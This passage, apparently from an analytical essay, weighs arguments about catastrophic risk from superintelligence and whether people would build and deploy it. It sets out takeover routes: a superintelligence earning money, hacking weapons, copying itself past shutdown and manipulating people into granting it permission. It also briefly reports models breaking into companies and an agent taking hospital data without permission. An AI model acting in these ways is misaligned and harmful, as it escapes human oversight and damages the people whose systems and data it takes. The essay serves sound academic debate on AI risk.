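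The estimate from this approach depends on which ways to survive are listed. If each of four ways has an independent 70 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is about 24 per cent. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that Cappelen and colleagues had left out a world in which well-aligned AIs restrain the others, and they agreed to add it. If that too has a 70 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about 17 per cent. An incomplete list therefore makes the risk look too large, whereas Carlsmith's critics feared that a long list of conditions for catastrophe would make it look too small.

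Swoboda and colleagues go back to something closer to the 2014 version. Their summary again relies on rapid self-improvement to produce a system too clever to stop. They mention that people will want to use AI to solve problems, but none of the steps in their summary is about whether anybody would release this system.

Swoboda and colleagues treat the human decisions as an objection, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. People could refuse to build a superintelligence, refuse it control of resources or weapons, stop short of a fully automated economy, or shut it down. They discuss an article in which Blake Richards and three colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money, hack into weapons systems and copy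 itself, so the later checkpoints are unlikely to help. They consider the first checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

That example now looks less decisive. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 because their own models had broken into real companies, whereas an open letter had not brought about a pause. The reply about later checkpoints also assumes a system already far cleverer than people, so it doesn't cover the years before that, when shutting a system down might still work.

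Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, leave out the deployment premise because their claim is conditional. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he began his answer with "If we build it". The objection that people might not build it doesn't contradict this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares want people not to build it, and MIRI, Soares's institute, has published a draft treaty on the book's website.

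The total risk from superintelligence depends on how likely somebody is to build it, as well as on how likely catastrophe is if they do. Suppose that catastrophe is 95 per cent likely if somebody builds a superintelligence, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of somebody doing so. The risk from that source is 47.5 per cent. If a treaty cuts the chance of building to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 9.5 per cent. Objections about who would build the system affect the chance of building, while Garfinkel's doubts about release affect the chance of catastrophe once it is built. Yudkowsky and Soares think release matters little. According to The Spectator, they accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people's permission to operate at first, but they think it might manipulate people into granting it.

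Ngo had suggested that a field's arguments might shift because the original authors changed their minds, because newcomers disagreed with them, or because readers had misunderstood what the authors were emphasising. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have changed his mind about release. Disagreement from newcomers best explains the change in the deployment premise, since Carlsmith and others developed a new version while the old one remained in use, as it still is.

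Other writers have moved further from the original argument. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) suggests that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock brings them down together. This would only require people to release more systems of the kind they already use, not a superintelligence. Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to make terrible weapons, rather than its escape from control. Garfinkel's objection about useless systems doesn't apply to this danger, because a perfectly obedient system would be very useful and companies would be glad to sell it. Nielsen even worries that alignment research speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. Adamczewski had seen the same move away from alignment in 2019.

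*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), the most detailed recent attack on Carlsmith's version of the argument, largely leaves the premise about builders' incentives unchallenged. As a reviewer, Thorstad had given that premise only a 20 per cent chance. In the 2026 paper he restates all six premises and mentions several that a critic might reject, but the incentives premise isn't among them. That doesn't mean he accepts it, but his own target is instrumental convergence.

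Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim doesn't establish the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

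Thorstad likewise sees no good evidence that people will build and release systems as misaligned as the argument for catastrophe requires. Such systems would have to care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it to achieve some other goal. He finds it easy to believe that companies will release misaligned systems if caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea counts as misalignment. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

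That shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, which is a fair reply to stories about machines that take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system will do, since the OpenAI agent that took the hospital data had also questioned the ethics of its actions. But downloading data without permission is very far from disempowering humanity, so that incident doesn't establish the kind of misalignment Thorstad doubts. His objection would still stand even if companies released every system they built.
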